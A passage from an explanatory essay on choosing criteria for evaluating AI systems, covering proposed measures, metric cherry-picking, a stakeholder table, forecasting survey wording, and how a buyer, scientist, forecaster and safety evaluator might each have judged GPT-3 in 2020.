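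A 2025 conference in Cambridge produced a more detailed list of proposals, which *From Imitation to Insight*, by Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl, groups under five headings: how a system reaches its answers, how efficiently it learns in unfamiliar surroundings, whether it understands causes, how it affects people's well-being and safety, and how much energy it uses. To study how a system reaches its answers, researchers would publish its patterns of errors and response times, which can help show whether it reasoned out an answer or retrieved it. To test whether it understands causes, they might ask what would happen if some condition changed, instead of what usually comes next.

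These proposals fit the evidence better than any single score. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a similar argument about intelligence, that no one test is definitive but evidence accumulates. But a company with ten measures to choose from can advertise the three on which it scores best. The proposals also leave open how much lost skill a given saving is worth. The evaluator has to choose the measures in advance, publish all the results, and explain which ones would change the decision.

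### Choosing a criterion

| Who is asking | What to measure | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer | Net benefit on the buyer's own work | A comparison with the best alternative, at the full price and including checking |
| A scientist | Whether an explanation holds | Experiments that rival explanations could fail |
| A forecaster | The trend in capability, separately from prices and adoption | The same test on several generations of models |
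| A safety evaluator | The most harm a determined person or the system itself could do | The best of many attempts, with added tools and training |

Forecasters need to be especially careful with wording. In a 2023 survey that Aguilera Briones cites, experts gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Both questions were about what would be possible, not what employers would adopt, so most of the 69-year gap seems to come from the difference between "tasks" and "occupations". Many forecasters now expect far earlier dates, but a new survey could easily have the same problem.

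In July 2020 these four people could reasonably have reached four different verdicts on GPT-3. The buyer should usually have kept the existing software. The scientist had a good new puzzle, because a program trained only to predict words had begun to pick up tasks from a few examples. The forecaster should have taken the scaling curve seriously and written down what the next model would have to do to stay on it. The safety evaluator should have looked at how often people mistook GPT-3's news articles for human writing. People made this mistake more often with larger models, and a propagandist could have used the articles even if no newspaper wanted them.
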